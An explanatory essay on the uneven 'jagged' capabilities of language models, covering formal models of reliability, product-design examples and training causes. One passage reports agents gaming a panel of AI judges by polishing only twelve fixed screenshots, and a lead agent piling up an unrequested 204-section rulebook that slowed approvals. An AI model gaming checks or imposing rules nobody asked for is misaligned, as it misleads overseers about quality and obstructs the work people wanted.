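# Why language models are unreliable in open-ended use: the jagged capability frontier and what it means for designers

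## What the jagged frontier is and why open-ended products expose it

The jagged capability frontier is the uneven boundary between what an AI model can and cannot do. A model may solve a problem that would take a specialist a day and then fail at something most schoolchildren can do, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Writers mostly apply the term to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text or image it responds to. Some products run the model as an agent, which takes many steps with little human oversight and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring.

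Capability is what a model can do on average or at its best, while reliability is how dependably it does it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. That definition works well for a product with a short list of such conditions. Many products built on language models have no such list because their users may ask for anything, and the jagged frontier causes the most trouble in these products.

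### Where the idea came from

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven long before today's language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, as a forerunner of the idea of jaggedness. Language models do not fit the rule of thumb that the paradox provided, which was to expect reasoning to be easy for machines and perception to be hard. The paper cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks after only a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

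The term "jagged frontier" dates from September 2023, when a team that included Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick released a working paper on a field experiment with consultants. There was almost no rigorous field evidence on generative AI and professional work at the time, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The working paper described a frontier with some tasks that AI does easily and others, seemingly about as difficult, that lie beyond it. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues), appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Its abstract defines the frontier by the effect of AI assistance, which improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, even within one workflow. The first definition describes what a model can do, while the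 second describes how well a person works with a model, including when relying on it in the wrong place makes their work worse. Later writers, including Morris and colleagues, mostly use the term in the first sense.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media on 25 July 2024. His example was that a leading model had just answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and "it’s not always obvious which is which".

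The unevenness of language models' abilities is less of a problem than the difficulty of finding out what they can and can't do. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's concession that a calculator is also superhuman at some tasks and useless at others. But a calculator's keys show what it can do, so nobody is caught out. A chat box accepts any sentence, and Mollick's point was that it often takes human expertise to find out where AI works and where it doesn't.

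### Four kinds of unreliability

People who call a model unreliable may mean any of four things. One is that the model succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks no harder. This unevenness across tasks is the jagged frontier proper.

Variation across runs is a separate problem. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks among the likely words partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later.

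Models are also sensitive to wording, and can fail when a request is phrased differently but means the same thing. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. Every model that the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Those models are now several generations old, so the result illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 fail this way.

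Finally, a model may do well when a request arrives complete in a single message and worse when the same information is spread over several turns. Each reply depends on the whole exchange so far, including the model's own earlier guesses, so a misunderstanding in the second message can still cause errors in the tenth.

These failures can occur separately, and they need different remedies. If a model always fails at a certain kind of puzzle, its ability is uneven but its behavior is repeatable, and a designer who has found the gap can keep users away from it. A model that gets every sort of task right nine times in ten has no jagged frontier, but it is still too unreliable to handle payments. Running a prompt five times and taking the most common answer can help against chance variation, but not when the model makes the same mistake on all five runs. A user who sees one wrong answer usually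 can't tell which of the four failures caused it.

### Bounded and open-ended products

Suppose a company builds a tool that extracts the due date from supplier invoices. Before launch, the designer can have clerks record the correct dates from a thousand old invoices, run the model on the same invoices and count the mistakes. If most of the errors come from handwritten invoices or invoices with two dates, the designer can change the instructions, add a check that the due date falls after the invoice date, and send anything handwritten to a clerk. As long as future invoices resemble the ones tested, the error rate in the test is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. The model's frontier may be jagged elsewhere, but its failures at other tasks, such as chess, don't affect this tool.

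Suppose a studio uses a language model to play an innkeeper in a fantasy game, and players can type whatever they like. One asks the way to the castle. Another asks the innkeeper to work out how three travellers should split a bill. A third falsely insists that the king died yesterday, then comes back an hour later to see whether the innkeeper remembers the conversation. The studio can test a thousand questions of its own, but players choose what they ask, how they word it, in what order, and how long the conversation lasts. Users of a phone assistant have the same freedom, and a wrong answer matters more if they ask about a medicine.

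Bengio and colleagues call such settings open-ended domains, and say that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system in them. Employers don't test a new receptionist on every question a visitor might ask, either. They try a few and infer the rest, which mostly works because, as Mitchell observes, one kind of skill in a person often predicts similar skills. In language models it often does not. If the innkeeper correctly splits a bill between three travellers, that is weaker evidence than it would be for a person that it can also split the bill between four when one of them has already paid for the wine. Testing any product means inferring from the cases someone has tried how it will handle the rest. For the invoice tool, the untried cases are similar to the tested ones, while for the innkeeper they include anything a player might type.

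The evidence on what models do well fits this contrast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research, concludes that AI has passed documented baselines of human expert performance on tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. It finds that the frontier is still jagged on long-horizon reliability, genuine novelty and calibration (how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right). The two sorts of product differ by degree, though. A coding assistant accepts requests in any wording, but its users can run the code to see whether it works, a check that the innkeeper lacks.

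Rare failures can also have disproportionate effects. *The Shape of AI*, a post by Mollick on One Useful Thing, describes a project in which researchers used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of about twelve work-years, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for under one percent of the errors, yet by Mollick's account they were enough to keep a human expert in the process. The researchers knew where the gaps were, whereas the studio with the innkeeper may first learn of one from a player's screenshot.

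Differences among users also make open-ended use uneven. Morris and colleagues note that people differ in how well they write prompts, so the jaggedness they experience may not match the jaggedness a developer measures. People also use different products under the same brand, so some of the disagreement about how uneven AI is comes from people describing different systems. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy argued in 2026 that one group had formed its opinion of AI from the mistakes of a free chatbot or voice mode, while another was using the newest models with good software around them.

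### Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026

The frontier has moved a long way since the 9.11 question. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports on tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. He judged that the model almost qualified as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. In one test, he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this exist. The model read the source code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to colour the keys and take input from the knob and joystick, then produced six games that worked on the first try.

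In another test, Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model produced a website covering the 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. But he had asked for something fun and engaging, and the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "accurate and joyless". When he complained, the model built a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confidently about why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. The model fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had found none of them itself, although it had set critic agents to go over every word and fact-checkers to compare the claims with the sources.

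The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mollick had teams of agents build three-dimensional worlds. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, describes how the agents made 328 worlds in two days, of mixed quality and with repeated ideas. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents turned "polish" into an exam in which a panel of AI judges compared twelve fixed screenshots, and a new version had to beat the old one. Teams began to improve only those twelve views. The lead agent banned the practice and kept adding rules until, after twelve days, the project had a handbook of 204 sections and about 87,500 words that nobody had requested. Getting a new world approved took about a day. The checkers found and patched errors, but none checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull.

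Mollick concludes that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (hallucinations are invented facts that a model presents as true). This is only partly good news for designers, because the remaining failures are harder to identify. A designer can check a date on an invoice against the correct one, but whether a website is joyless depends on what the particular user hoped for. Mollick was unsure whether he was seeing a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness of the model.

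His tests are demonstrations by one skilled user who chose the tasks, so they show what sort of gaps remain and cannot show how common they are. Stephen Downes, a writer on educational technology, found them convincing in Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but could not afford to repeat them. Other observers have seen something similar, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. And when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

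### Are people not uneven too?

People are jagged too. Great mathematicians forget appointments, and plenty of good surgeons cannot cook. Morris and colleagues accept this, so they define jaggedness relative to people. Their proposed jaggedness index measures how far a model departs from the pattern of a human population's performance across a range of tasks. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth, and so would one that was worse than people by an equal margin at everything. A mathematician who forgets appointments fits the familiar human pattern, but it would be alarming if one could not say whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

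The reply is a good one, but the newest failures weaken it somewhat, because burdening a project with too many rules is a common human failing. Mollick, who teaches in a business school, points out that many people would fail a test of general intelligence if building a bureaucracy disqualified them.

A different objection is that unevenness will stop mattering. According to Mollick, the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that AI is improving so fast, while human ability stays mostly fixed, that even a model's weakest skills will eventually exceed the best human performance. Mollick doubts this, partly because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, a limitation that may be hard to fix. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but acknowledge that it could be temporary.

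Neither objection is much help to the studio with the innkeeper. Its designers could write the story around a character's strange abilities and gaps if they knew what they were. But they can't tell, before a player types a question, whether the answer will be any good.

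## A formal model: why a good average is not enough to build on

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) treats the jagged frontier as a problem of information and works out how much worse off users are when they don't know where an AI tool will fail. People often have a rough idea of how good a tool is on average, from benchmarks or its reputation. But they need to know its local reliability, meaning how likely it is to succeed on the request in front of them. Gans's model is much simpler than any real language model, so he can calculate exactly how far local reliability can differ from the average.

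### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places every possible task on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and this number drifts up and down at random along the line, following Brownian motion. The difference between the answers to two tasks averages zero, and its variance (the average squared deviation) equals the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, but the path is so rough that even a small step can change the answer noticeably.

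At some points on the line, the tool has the right answer. These known points represent what it learned in training or can look up. They are scattered at random, with an average of λ (lambda) per unit of length. For a task between two known points, the tool interpolates by drawing a straight line between the two known answers and reading off the value. Given these points, no other guess would do better, so all the remaining error comes from missing knowledge.

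How far off the guess is likely to be depends on where the task lies. If the nearest known points are at a and b and the task is at x, the expected squared error, or error variance, is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error variance is zero at either end of the gap and highest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 at a distance of 1 from the edge and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average variance over a whole gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. A user who sees only the tasks, and not the known points, cannot tell a safe position from a risky one.

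### Why requests tend to fall in the long gaps

With λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long. Requests fall, on average, in longer gaps than this, because long gaps take up more of the line and so contain more of the requests. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also affects bus passengers, who are more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than during a short one.

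Gans illustrates the paradox with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. Longer spans sag more. An engineer averaging the spans gets 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't.

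The effect is stronger when the known points lie at random. Gap lengths then follow an exponential distribution, in which a gap of length x has density λe^(−λx). The chance that a request lands in a gap of a given length depends on how common such gaps are and how long they are. Multiplying the density by x and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the density for the gaps that requests land in, λ²xe^(−λx), which has an average of 2/λ. The same average follows without the algebra, because wherever a request lands, the nearest known point on each side is on average 1/λ away, and the gap is the sum of those two distances.

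### When to rely on the tool blindly

Since the average error variance in a gap is one-sixth of its length, the answer to a random request has an expected error variance of 2/λ ÷ 6 = 1/(3λ). Gans sets the value of an error-free answer at 1 and the value of doing without the tool at 0. An answer with error variance σ² is worth 1 − σ²/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. This tolerance is high for someone drafting a birthday message, who can spot and fix a bad line, and low for someone working out the dose of a medicine. A user who cannot see the gaps has to make one decision for all tasks. Relying on the tool is worthwhile only if its average value is at least zero, which means q must be at least 1/(3λ).

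Someone who assumed that requests fall in average gaps would expect an error variance of only 1/(6λ), and would start relying on the tool at half the tolerance it requires. Gans uses this to explain why staff often find a tool worse than promised after managers buy it because of its benchmark scores, even though, in his account, both groups read their own evidence correctly.

That explanation assumes that the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, for instance by asking the same number of questions about each subject regardless of how much of the real work it takes up. Gans thinks benchmarks often come close to this. But a benchmark that drew its questions at random from real requests would report 1/(3λ), and managers and staff would agree.

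### What scaling changes

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. Gans represents scaling as an increase in λ. If λ doubles, the expected error variance halves, and so does the tolerance that blind reliance requires. No task gets worse, because a new known point can only split a gap. But the new points land at random, so the long gaps stay long relative to the average, and a random request still falls in a gap twice the average length. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge would give spans of 1 and 4 metres. The average length of the span the walker is on would drop from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the walk would still be on the longer spans.

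The danger can shrink even when the relative unevenness stays constant. A walker who would fall through an 8-metre span may be safe on a 4-metre one, and for any fixed tolerance there is some λ at which blind reliance is worthwhile. But scaling doesn't remove the surprises, because even a much better tool does far worse than its own average in some places.

A developer who knew where the long gaps were could do better than scatter new points at random. If an engineer adds one pylon to each ten-metre stretch of the original bridge, placing it in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while placing it in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. The plain average of the spans is 3.3 metres either way. Gans proves that, in general, the benefit of splitting a gap grows with the square of its length. On a benchmark that counts every gap equally,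 the score improves by the same amount wherever the new point goes, so a developer working to raise it has no reason to look for the longest gaps.

### What a map of the weak spots is worth

Gans next considers a user who can see each task's error variance beforehand and uses the tool only where that variance is below q. This user never does worse than one who relies on the tool blindly. The tool benefits this user even when blind reliance would leave them worse off, because some tasks always lie close to a known point.

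At the break-even tolerance, q = 1/(3λ), blind reliance is worth zero. Under Gans's formulas, the same tool is worth about 0.34 per request to a user with a perfect map, who uses it for about 61% of requests and handles the rest some other way. At half that tolerance, blind reliance loses 1 per request, while the user with the map still gains about 0.18.

A map helps most when the tool is near the break-even point, because there are few tasks worth giving a much worse tool and few worth keeping from a much better one. By the same calculation, human review of each task for local reliability is worthwhile at break-even if it costs less than 0.34 of the value of a perfect answer. Gans concludes that such reviews help most when a system is almost good enough.

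A map also shows where extra effort would help most. Many AI products have a slower "reasoning" mode, which spends more computing power on each answer. Gans treats it as a second, imperfect estimate that the tool combines with its first. If the second estimate has an error variance of 1, combining the two reduces the error variance in the middle of a gap of length 8 from 2 to 0.67. In the middle of a gap of length 2, it reduces the variance only from 0.5 to 0.33, an eighth as much for the same computing power. If reasoning is worth its computing power anywhere, the best policy is to answer quickly near known points and use reasoning farther away. Where even reasoning would leave too much error, the tool should not answer.

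### Why the map takes so long to draw

Real users have no such map, so they have to learn from experience where a tool works. Gans models a user who assumes that similar tasks are about equally reliable and always tests the tool where its reliability is least certain. After t tests, the greatest remaining uncertainty is at most roughly proportional to γ/t, where γ (gamma) is the most that t tests could reveal about the map. γ grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways and when reliability changes more abruptly from one task to the next, which weakens this guarantee. Tasks can differ in far more ways in an open conversation than in a workflow built on fixed templates.

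This theorem puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning. Gans calls it "a speed limit on mastery", but it doesn't rule out faster learning. Simple counting is a better argument that learning has to be slow. If one test tells the user about a tenth of the range in each dimension along which tasks vary, covering one dimension takes ten tests, two take a hundred, and six take a million.

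Users also stop testing where they have had bad results, which leads to what Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose the studio with the innkeeper finds that its model cannot split a bill, and bars arithmetic from the game. It then collects no more evidence about arithmetic, so if a later version splits bills perfectly, the studio won't notice. In the strict form of this result, users get no benefit from an improvement until they try a task close enough to the improved one. This assumes they learn only from their own use, but a real studio can read the release notes or ask another studio. Gans also assumes that updates never make the model worse at any task. If they can, the studio has good reason to keep its ban until it has run new tests.

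### A product with three kinds of request

Telling requests apart is useful even in a model without lines and gaps. Suppose a rail company wants to put an assistant on its website. Timetable questions make up 70% of the traffic, and the model gets 98% of them right. Fare questions make up 20%, and it gets 80% right. Refund questions make up the other 10%, and it gets only 30% right. For the company, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth either −10 or −5, and a question the assistant turns away is worth 0.

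| Questions about | Share of traffic | Success rate | Contribution if a failure costs 10 | Contribution if a failure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 70% | 98% | +0.546 | +0.616 |
| Fares | 20% | 80% | −0.240 | −0.040 |
| Refunds | 10% | 30% | −0.670 | −0.320 |
| Everything | 100% | 87.6% | −0.364 | +0.256 |

The last two columns give the value per request, counting all requests received. For timetables with a failure cost of 10, for example, this value is 0.7 × (0.98 − 0.02 × 10) = 0.546.

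If failures cost 10, an assistant that answers everything loses 0.364 per request, although it is right seven times out of eight. With the same model and travellers, an assistant that answers only timetable questions earns 0.546 per request. At that cost, the company can make money from the model only if it can tell the kinds of question apart. If failures cost 5, answering everything earns 0.256 per request, but answering only timetable questions earns 0.616.

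The 87.6% is the correct average for this traffic, so there is no inspection paradox here. We can calculate from it that answering everything loses money when a failure costs 10, but not how much the company could earn by answering only some of the questions. A second model that gets 90% of every kind of question right has a higher average, but at the same failure cost it loses 0.1 per request, and sorting the questions cannot help because all of them are equally risky. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) conclude more generally that once people combine an AI's predictions with their own checks and other tools, training it for the highest overall accuracy is usually not the best choice.

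*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a rule for when to answer. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, t is 10/11, or about 91%, and only the timetable questions are above it. With a penalty of 5, t is 5/6, or about 83%, and the fare questions are just below it.

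The sorting does not have to be perfect. If the company recognises only refund questions and passes them to staff, the assistant gains 0.306 per request at a failure cost of 10, so most of the improvement comes from catching the worst tenth of the traffic. A filter that lets every timetable question through breaks even if it stops 40% of fare questions and 40% of refund questions. Refusals may also annoy travellers. If each refusal costs the company 0.5 and each failure costs 5, the company should answer fare questions rather than refuse them, since answering loses only 0.2 per question on average.

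Sorting questions is easy in this example because each kind of question has its own topic. But a jagged model might be right about the last train to York and wrong about the last train to York that meets a particular bus. A filter based only on topic would let both questions through, so the designer needs some sign of how reliable the model is on each request, such as the model's confidence.

A model's default behaviour may be a poor guide to when it should answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a test of Gemma 27B, one of Google's openly available models. When it wasn't told how confident it had to be, the model answered if its confidence was above about 39%. Even if that confidence were accurate, this cutoff would suit a product in which a wrong answer did about 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which is far from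 the rail company's position. When given a threshold, the model took it into account but gave too little weight to its own confidence, which made it moderately over-cautious.

### How far the assumptions hold

Gans's model assumes that users do not choose their tasks and that requests land anywhere on the line with equal probability. Real users bring some tasks far more often than others, and they may keep to what has worked before, though how well they can judge this has to be tested experimentally. A later version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), allows for differences in use. A tool does worse in an organisation than on a benchmark exactly when the organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst. A tool can also do better in use than on a benchmark. The rail assistant would score 69.3% on a benchmark with equal numbers of questions about timetables,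 fares and refunds, but it achieves 87.6% on real traffic. If travellers started looking up train times in an app, leaving the assistant with 20% timetable questions and 40% of each other kind, its success rate would fall to 63.6% without any change in the model. Gans therefore wants developers to publish results by category, so that buyers can weight them by their own use.

The first version of the model assumes that even the blind user knows how good the tool is on average. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and whether to check the result. Workers who overestimate the AI's chance of success hand over too much, and quality falls under a wider range of conditions. Those who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of the gains but also avoid some of the losses.

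The rail example also treats every question as separate. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a blog post, argues that unevenness is an advantage when it is easy to send each task to whoever does it better, person or machine, but that it limits the gains when strong and weak tasks can't be separated. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a job, and succeeds 98% of the time at each of nine steps but 30% of the time at the tenth. It completes about 25% of its jobs. A person who took over the weak step and got it right 98% of the time would raise that to 82%. If the weak step can't be separated from the rest, the agent's success at the other nine is of little use.

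*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) reaches a similar condition in a theory of wages. It models problems that require two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead of people in one and behind in the other. If people and machines can combine partial solutions, and people are strong enough in the kind of knowledge they are better at, labour income is highest when AI is deliberately uneven. If they can exchange only complete solutions, and people are weak enough in the kind they are worse at, labour income is highest when AI is strong in both.

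Gans's basic formula makes losses proportional to error variance, which describes small mistakes better than disasters. In an extension, he treats large errors as disproportionately more harmful. Users with a lot at stake may then be right to prefer a tool with a worse average but fewer extreme failures, while users with little at stake prefer the one with the better average.

Less realistically, the tool has a complete list of its known points. It could calculate and report its error variance for any task, so the blind user lacks this information only because nobody passes it on. A language model has no such list, and any confidence it expresses is an estimate that may be wrong. The gains from a perfect map are therefore an upper limit on what real warnings could achieve.

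The factor of two in the inspection paradox comes from placing the known points at random. Gans gives a general formula that covers other arrangements. The gap around a random request is on average 1 + CV² times as long as the average gap, where CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average). The CV is 0 for evenly spaced points, so the paradox disappears, and 1 for random points, which gives the factor of two. The factor can grow without limit if a few gaps are enormous.

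The most restrictive assumption is that all tasks lie on a single line, because real requests differ in subject, wording, length and much else. With more than one dimension there are no simple gaps, so Gans divides the space into cells, each containing everything closer to one known point than to any other. A random request is still more likely to fall in a large cell than in a small one, but the effect weakens as dimensions are added. For randomly scattered points, the formula that Járai-Szabó and Néda propose in *On the size-distribution of Poisson Voronoi cells* implies that on a line, the cell around a random request is on average 1.5 times the size of the average cell. This figure is lower than the one for gaps because each cell combines halves of two neighbouring gaps, which evens out the extremes. In two dimensions the factor is about 1.28, according to *Distribution of Cell Area in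 Bounded Poisson Voronoi Tessellations* (2016). In three it is about 1.18, based on the variance given in *Statistical Topology of Three-Dimensional Poisson-Voronoi Cells and Cell Boundary Networks* (2014). Irlbeck, Kabluchko and Müller (2025), in *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions*, cite a proof that when the number of dimensions is very large, almost all cells have nearly the same volume.

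In a space like that, almost every request would be about equally far from the nearest known point. If error depends mainly on that distance, the tool would be about equally reliable everywhere, with hardly any jagged frontier. Random scatter can therefore explain the unevenness only if the differences that matter between requests run along a few dimensions. Gans suggests reading his line as the main direction in which tasks vary within one workflow. He also mentions that known points may be dense in some regions and sparse in others. In that case, the tool would stay weak in whole areas as it grew, because of what its developers trained it on.

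## Where the unevenness comes from: training and small test networks

Gans scatters his known points at random, but developers don't train language models on a random sample of possible tasks. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either stage could make a model uneven, because some subjects and forms of question are much rarer in text than others, and some tasks are much easier to score. The tasks a model practises may also differ from the work people later give it.

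In the largest models, all these causes act together, and outsiders can rarely see enough of the training to separate them. Much of the clearest evidence therefore comes from networks small enough that the experimenter knows everything that went into their training.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) invented a language for the puzzle with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle. Each sentence gave the starting board and then listed the moves. He picked a million boards at random, had a conventional algorithm solve them, and trained a small GPT (the type of network behind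 ChatGPT) from scratch on the solutions.

The model learned to solve 99.9% of random boards. It played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, solved two others by a different route, and failed on two. It could not have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. The model had given its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so a designer watching for low confidence would have had no warning.

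Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards probably include none. Nearly solved boards did come up all the time, because every solution passes through one at the end. But by then the model had a long list of moves to go on, and it never had to start from such a board. Coverage depends on the form in which a situation comes up as well as on the situation itself.

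Thin coverage in the training data was enough to produce a jagged frontier in this model, which had no reinforcement learning. We can't infer from this how much of the unevenness of Claude or GPT has the same cause, because their training text is far more varied, and people who write about puzzles write about easy ones too.

### Adding the missing examples

If missing examples cause a weakness, adding them should fix it. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tried this on grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 million tokens of web text. They then tested it on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. In nine of the 67 categories, the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

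For each weak category, the researchers replaced 1% of the training text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 sentences of that type. Accuracy improved in eight of the nine categories. It rose from 20.9% to 69.4% in the category that contrasts grammatical sentences like "Only the guests Anna likes ever stay" with ungrammatical ones like "The guests only Anna likes ever stay". The same amount of synthetic text without the targeted sentences did not produce a comparable gain.

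In a category about words like "himself", roughly 30 training examples raised a small model's accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama-3 70B, which is more than 500 times as large and trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%, so training on more text had not made up for a lack of relevant examples.

Two of the eight improved categories stayed below 50%, and the ninth got slightly worse with the full dose. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not test the method on models with billions of parameters. Rarity also affects some constructions more than others. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), replacing common words with rare ones lowered six models' average accuracy on one set of passive sentences from 91.4% to 76.2%. On some other constructions, one of the study's two scoring methods showed almost no change.

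Some information may be missing from text no matter how much developers collect. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models lack a training signal for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as lifelong learning and monitoring one's own thinking. For example, a written answer rarely records how its writer came to doubt the first draft.

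### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers have put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's results. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. Because nobody has to read the attempts, developers can run huge numbers of them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) points out that creative writing and subjective questions have no unambiguous right answer to check against. For these, developers mainly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict which replies people prefer and scores the first model's replies accordingly. A bad reply can get a high score from this second model more easily than a wrong answer can pass a check against a maths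 answer key.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on verifiable rewards with RLHF in a controlled experiment. The researchers kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts the same, and varied only the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but the gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from RLHF, as one would expect if training on checkable tasks makes models uneven. But RLHF on open-ended prompts also brought large gains in reasoning and coding, so skills carry over between the two kinds of task, though more strongly from open-ended tasks to checkable ones.

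Gains from this training also carry over between checkable subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers mathematics, code, general reasoning and queries in the database language SQL. The researchers trained models on one subject and calculated a bound on their accuracy in another. In nine of the twelve pairings, the bound was better than the one for the model before this training. Training on mathematics improved the results in all the other subjects, but training on SQL made the result for mathematics about four points worse.

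These results bear on a theory by Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Each training step changes a model's parameters slightly, and an ability improves to the extent that the change points in the right direction for it. Shu and Wei assign every ability a share of each step, with the shares adding up to 1. They measure jaggedness by the variance of the gains. Three abilities that improved by 9, 0 and 0 points would score 18, while three that improved by 3 points each would score 0, even if they had started at very different levels.

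When the total amount of training is fixed, devoting more of it to mathematics leaves less for other abilities, such as staying consistent over a long conversation. Shu and Wei prove, under simplifying assumptions, that abilities improve unequally if they keep receiving unequal shares of training. In their theory, giving one ability a larger share also lowers the guaranteed gains for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough that practice at one helps another. Their paper has no experiments on real models, so it doesn't show how often abilities overlap this much. The benefits of mathematics training suggest that the trade-off is sometimes mild.

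### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Discussing forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, they argue that most evaluations of its progress towards this use tasks where success is easy to verify.

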